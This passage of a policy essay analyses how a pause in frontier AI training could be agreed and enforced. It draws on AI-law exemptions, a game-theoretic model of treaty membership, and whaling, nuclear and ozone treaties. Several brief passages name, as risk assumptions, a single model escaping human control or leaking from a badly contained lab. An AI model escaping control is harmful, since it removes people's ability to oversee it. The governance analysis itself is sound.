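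Late in 2026, Anthropic delayed some work without waiting for Appendix A. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated November 30, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable.

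The 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between that work and capabilities research. This is a fair objection, and Australia made the same one to Japan's research whaling permits. In June the newsletter had called Anthropic's offer to slow down if its rivals did "a pledge that never has to be kept". It also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. But because Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, the newsletter accepts that the delay happened.

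### What the law leaves out

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both contain exclusions that legislators drafting a pause law would probably be pressed to copy, though neither requires anyone to pause.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act does apply if a company sells the same system to an army and to banks, or if a military system moves to civilian use.

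The Act also excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. This suits a law about products. A company that sells a research model brings it under the Act, whereas Japan could sell the meat from its research whales. But the exclusion would undermine a pause, because training happens before the sale. The EU expects makers of the largest models to manage risks during development, but mainly for models they intend to put on the market. OpenAI's document on its legal duties covers models it has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

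The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. The convention does not cover national defence, or research on systems not yet available for use unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

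Every member government must apply the convention's rules to public bodies and to firms acting for them. For other private companies, each government declares whether it will apply the same rules or address the risks by "other appropriate measures", and it may amend that declaration later. The United States and some other governments had reportedly wanted a treaty limited to public bodies. The compromise brought them in, but it means one member country can hold its AI companies to the convention's rules while another does not.

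Even a small exemption can leave enough computing power for a dangerous training run. Suppose a pause covers a developer's 100,000 chips except for 10,000 reserved for military customers. At the earlier rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the exempt chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. California's law begins to apply to runs of that size.

| Provision | What opens the exit | Who decides |
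|---|---|---|
| Whaling objection | Notice within 90 days | The objecting government |
| Whaling research permit | A stated scientific purpose | The government that issues it, though a court can review it |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | A rival's weaker safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Appendix A | Too little evidence about rivals | Anthropic |
| EU AI Act exclusions | A purely military use, or research before sale | European regulators and courts |
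| Council of Europe convention | National security, defence, or a declaration about private firms | Mainly each government |

In most of these cases, the party that wants to leave decides for itself whether it may. The AI Act is the main exception, because a company that calls its product military has to convince somebody else that it is.

### Why only three of six would stop

In the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would join an environmental treaty without a world government to enforce it. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The simplest form of his model also applies to a pause in AI training.

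Suppose there are six parties, which could be companies or countries. Each one that stops training makes the world safer, which is worth 1 to every party, including itself, but it loses 2.5 by stopping. A party would gain 1 and lose 2.5 if it stopped alone, so it doesn't stop. If all six stop, each gains 6 and loses 2.5, for a net gain of 3.5.

The parties first decide whether to sign an agreement. Those that sign then do whatever is best for them as a group. If *k* parties have signed, each one that stops training brings the group a gain of *k* and a loss of 2.5. Two signatories would keep training because the gain of 2 is smaller than the loss, but three would stop because the gain of 3 is larger.

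| Parties that sign and stop | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets | A signatory that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.5 | None outside | 5 |

Three is the only stable size for the group that pauses. In a group of six, any member can raise its payoff from 3.5 to 5 by leaving while the other five keep pausing. Members of groups of five and four also gain by leaving. In a group of three, a member that left would get 0 instead of 0.5, because the remaining two would go back to training, so it stays. No outsider wants to join the three either, since that would cut its payoff from 3 to 1.5.

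The three signatories get a total of 1.5, while the three outsiders, who did nothing, get 9. Together that is 10.5, half of the 21 that a full pause would bring.

In general, the size of the stable group is the smallest whole number above the cost of stopping divided by the benefit to each party. If stopping cost 5.5 instead of 2.5, all six would sign, but each would gain only 0.5. So everyone signs only when each party gains little from the agreement.

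Opt-outs can hide how few parties a treaty binds. A treaty that six parties sign and three opt out of has the same effect as a treaty with three members, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of its reach. Many parties may also sign because signing commits them to little. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the White House agreement of September 2026 is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Even so, the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting and did not sign.

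The parties in the model are identical, but real ones differ in how much they fear the danger and how much they would lose by stopping. Outsiders in the model also gain only safety from the others' restraint, but in AI they might gain much more. Anthropic wrote in June that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). That would make staying out more attractive than the table suggests.

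### When one party is enough

In Barrett's model, each party that stops does some good whatever the others do, just as a spared whale stays alive even if Norway kills a different one. The benefits of pausing AI training at a capability threshold may not add up this way. If a single model beyond human control could cause a global disaster, it could still do so no matter how many other developers had stopped.

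Suppose six developers would each build a dangerous model, after 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 and 24 months. Without a pause, the first one appears in month 6. If the three fastest developers stop before building one, the first appears in month 15, a delay of nine months. If only the three slowest stop, there is no delay. If everyone except the third-fastest stops, the first appears in month 12, so five of the six developers have given up their models for a six-month delay.

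The delay also depends on how the pause affects those still training. When the leader stops in month 6, the fourth developer has nine months of work left. If it then hires the leaders' staff, wins their customers and moves 1.5 times as fast, it needs only six months and reaches the danger in month 12. If all three developers still training had relied on the leaders' methods and now move at half speed, the fourth needs 18 months and is still the first to reach the danger, in month 24. The same pause by the same three companies delays the danger by 6 months in the first case and 18 in the second, so it matters a great deal whether Chinese developers depend on American models.

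Any safeguards developed during the pause must also reach every developer, because safeguards that only the pausing group installs do not help if the danger comes from outside it.

This assumption also changes who would sign. Suppose a full stop is worth 6 to each party, as before, but a partial stop is worth nothing. If only five parties stopped, each would lose 2.5, so they would restart. If all six stopped, each would get 3.5, and a party that left would get 0 because the others would restart. The only stable outcomes are now a full pause and no pause at all.

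That is more encouraging than Barrett's result, as long as every party sees the danger. If one party thinks avoiding the danger is worth 2 instead of 6, it expects to lose 0.5 by joining, so it stays out and the pause never starts.

The dangers of advanced AI probably include some that grow as the technology spreads and some that a single system could cause. Help with cyberattacks does more harm the more widely it is available, and every badly contained laboratory adds to the chance of an escape. A partial pause lowers these risks for as long as it holds, but it only delays the danger from a single uncontrolled superintelligence.

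### What can be said for opt-outs

Governments might never have accepted majority votes on whaling without a way to opt out of the results. Norway could opt out and has stayed in the commission throughout, while Iceland could not and left, rejoining only when it could do so with a reservation. While a country remains a member, it reports its catches and hears other governments' complaints about them. Those governments would lose both the reports and the hearing if it left.

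This argument supports letting a hesitant company or country join a pause on easier terms at first. A partial member could report its large training runs and share test results before it agreed to stop any training. A public exemption is also easier to plan around than secret cheating, and OpenAI's clause at least requires an announcement.

The whaling record does not fully support the argument, because leaving is not always worse than staying with an exemption. Japan hunted under permits as a member for three decades. When it left, it stopped whaling in the Antarctic, and its total catch in 2023 was smaller than its earlier target of 333 whales for the Antarctic alone. The argument is weakest where one party can cause the disaster alone, because the party most likely to want an exemption is the one that is close to the threshold and means to cross it.

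If the parties cannot agree without an exemption, they can limit the damage by setting a fixed quota of chips and having the exemption expire unless the other parties renew it. An outside reviewer, rather than the party using the exemption, should judge whether its use is justified. The court that ruled against Japan's whaling programme compared the number of whales killed with the research produced, and a reviewer could similarly compare a company's exempt computation with its published safety work. Japan responded to the ruling by starting a new, smaller programme, so the reviewer would also need the power to reject later applications.

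### Nobody stops until enough parties join

A treaty can also require the parties that matter to sign before it takes effect. Suppose the agreement in the first six-party game takes effect only if all six sign. A party that refuses then gets 0 instead of 5, because nobody stops, so each party does better by signing and getting 3.5.

Requiring a minimum number of members works only if the other parties would really hold back when one refuses to join. Five parties that went ahead without the sixth would get 2.5 each, which is better than nothing, so the sixth may guess that they will give in. If one party is enough to cause the disaster, the threat to hold back is much easier to believe, because five parties gain little by pausing without the sixth. The requirement therefore suits a pause meant to prevent a shared catastrophe better than it suits most environmental treaties.

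If a limit takes effect only after every named country ratifies it, the least willing country can block it for all the others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named countries with nuclear technology. Most of the world has ratified it, but the holdouts among the 44 have included the United States, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Thirty years after its adoption, the treaty is still not in force.

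The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been of some use even though it is not in force. Its monitoring network is running, and since 1998 only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device. Governments have mostly behaved as though the ban applied, but the treaty does not yet legally require them to, and on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force.

A treaty can avoid giving every country a veto by requiring fewer ratifications to take effect. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, needed only 11 countries, provided that they accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. An AI agreement could similarly require members that own, say, 90 percent of advanced AI chips. That would ensure that the pause was not confined to small developers, though the other 10 percent might be enough for one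 dangerous training run. The Council of Europe's convention needs only five ratifications, including three by Council members, so it can take effect easily, but it does not require countries with frontier developers to be among the five.

### Making it expensive to stay out

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing the restricted chemicals from those countries, and later to stop exporting to them. A country outside the treaty would lose both its suppliers and its foreign customers. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

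In the six-party game, a penalty of more than 1.5 on each outsider is enough to keep all six parties in the group. If the penalty is 2, a party that leaves gets 5 − 2 = 3, which is less than the 3.5 it gets by staying.

Trade limits helped the protocol succeed, but so did the substitutes companies had found for many of the chemicals, which lowered the cost of joining. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay. The delay was an opt-out too, but it had an end date and went to countries whose emissions were small at the time. A pause could similarly let countries without a frontier developer train models up to a fixed cap while the leaders waited.

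For AI, chips are the obvious thing to withhold. Members that controlled the supply of advanced chips could refuse to sell them to any country outside the pause. They could also refuse outsiders access to their best models, which would make those models harder to distill.

The threat to Japan's fishing fleets got Japan to drop its objection to the whaling ban, but the ban still exempted research, and Japan moved its whaling under that exemption. A chip embargo that exempted military projects would similarly invite countries to move AI training into those projects.

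A penalty also has to depend on what the other side does. The United States already restricts advanced chips to China for unrelated reasons, and China would gain nothing by joining a pause if those controls stayed as they were. American negotiators would have to offer to relax them for as long as China kept to the pause. But a country would need those same chips to train a dangerous model if it later abandoned the pause.
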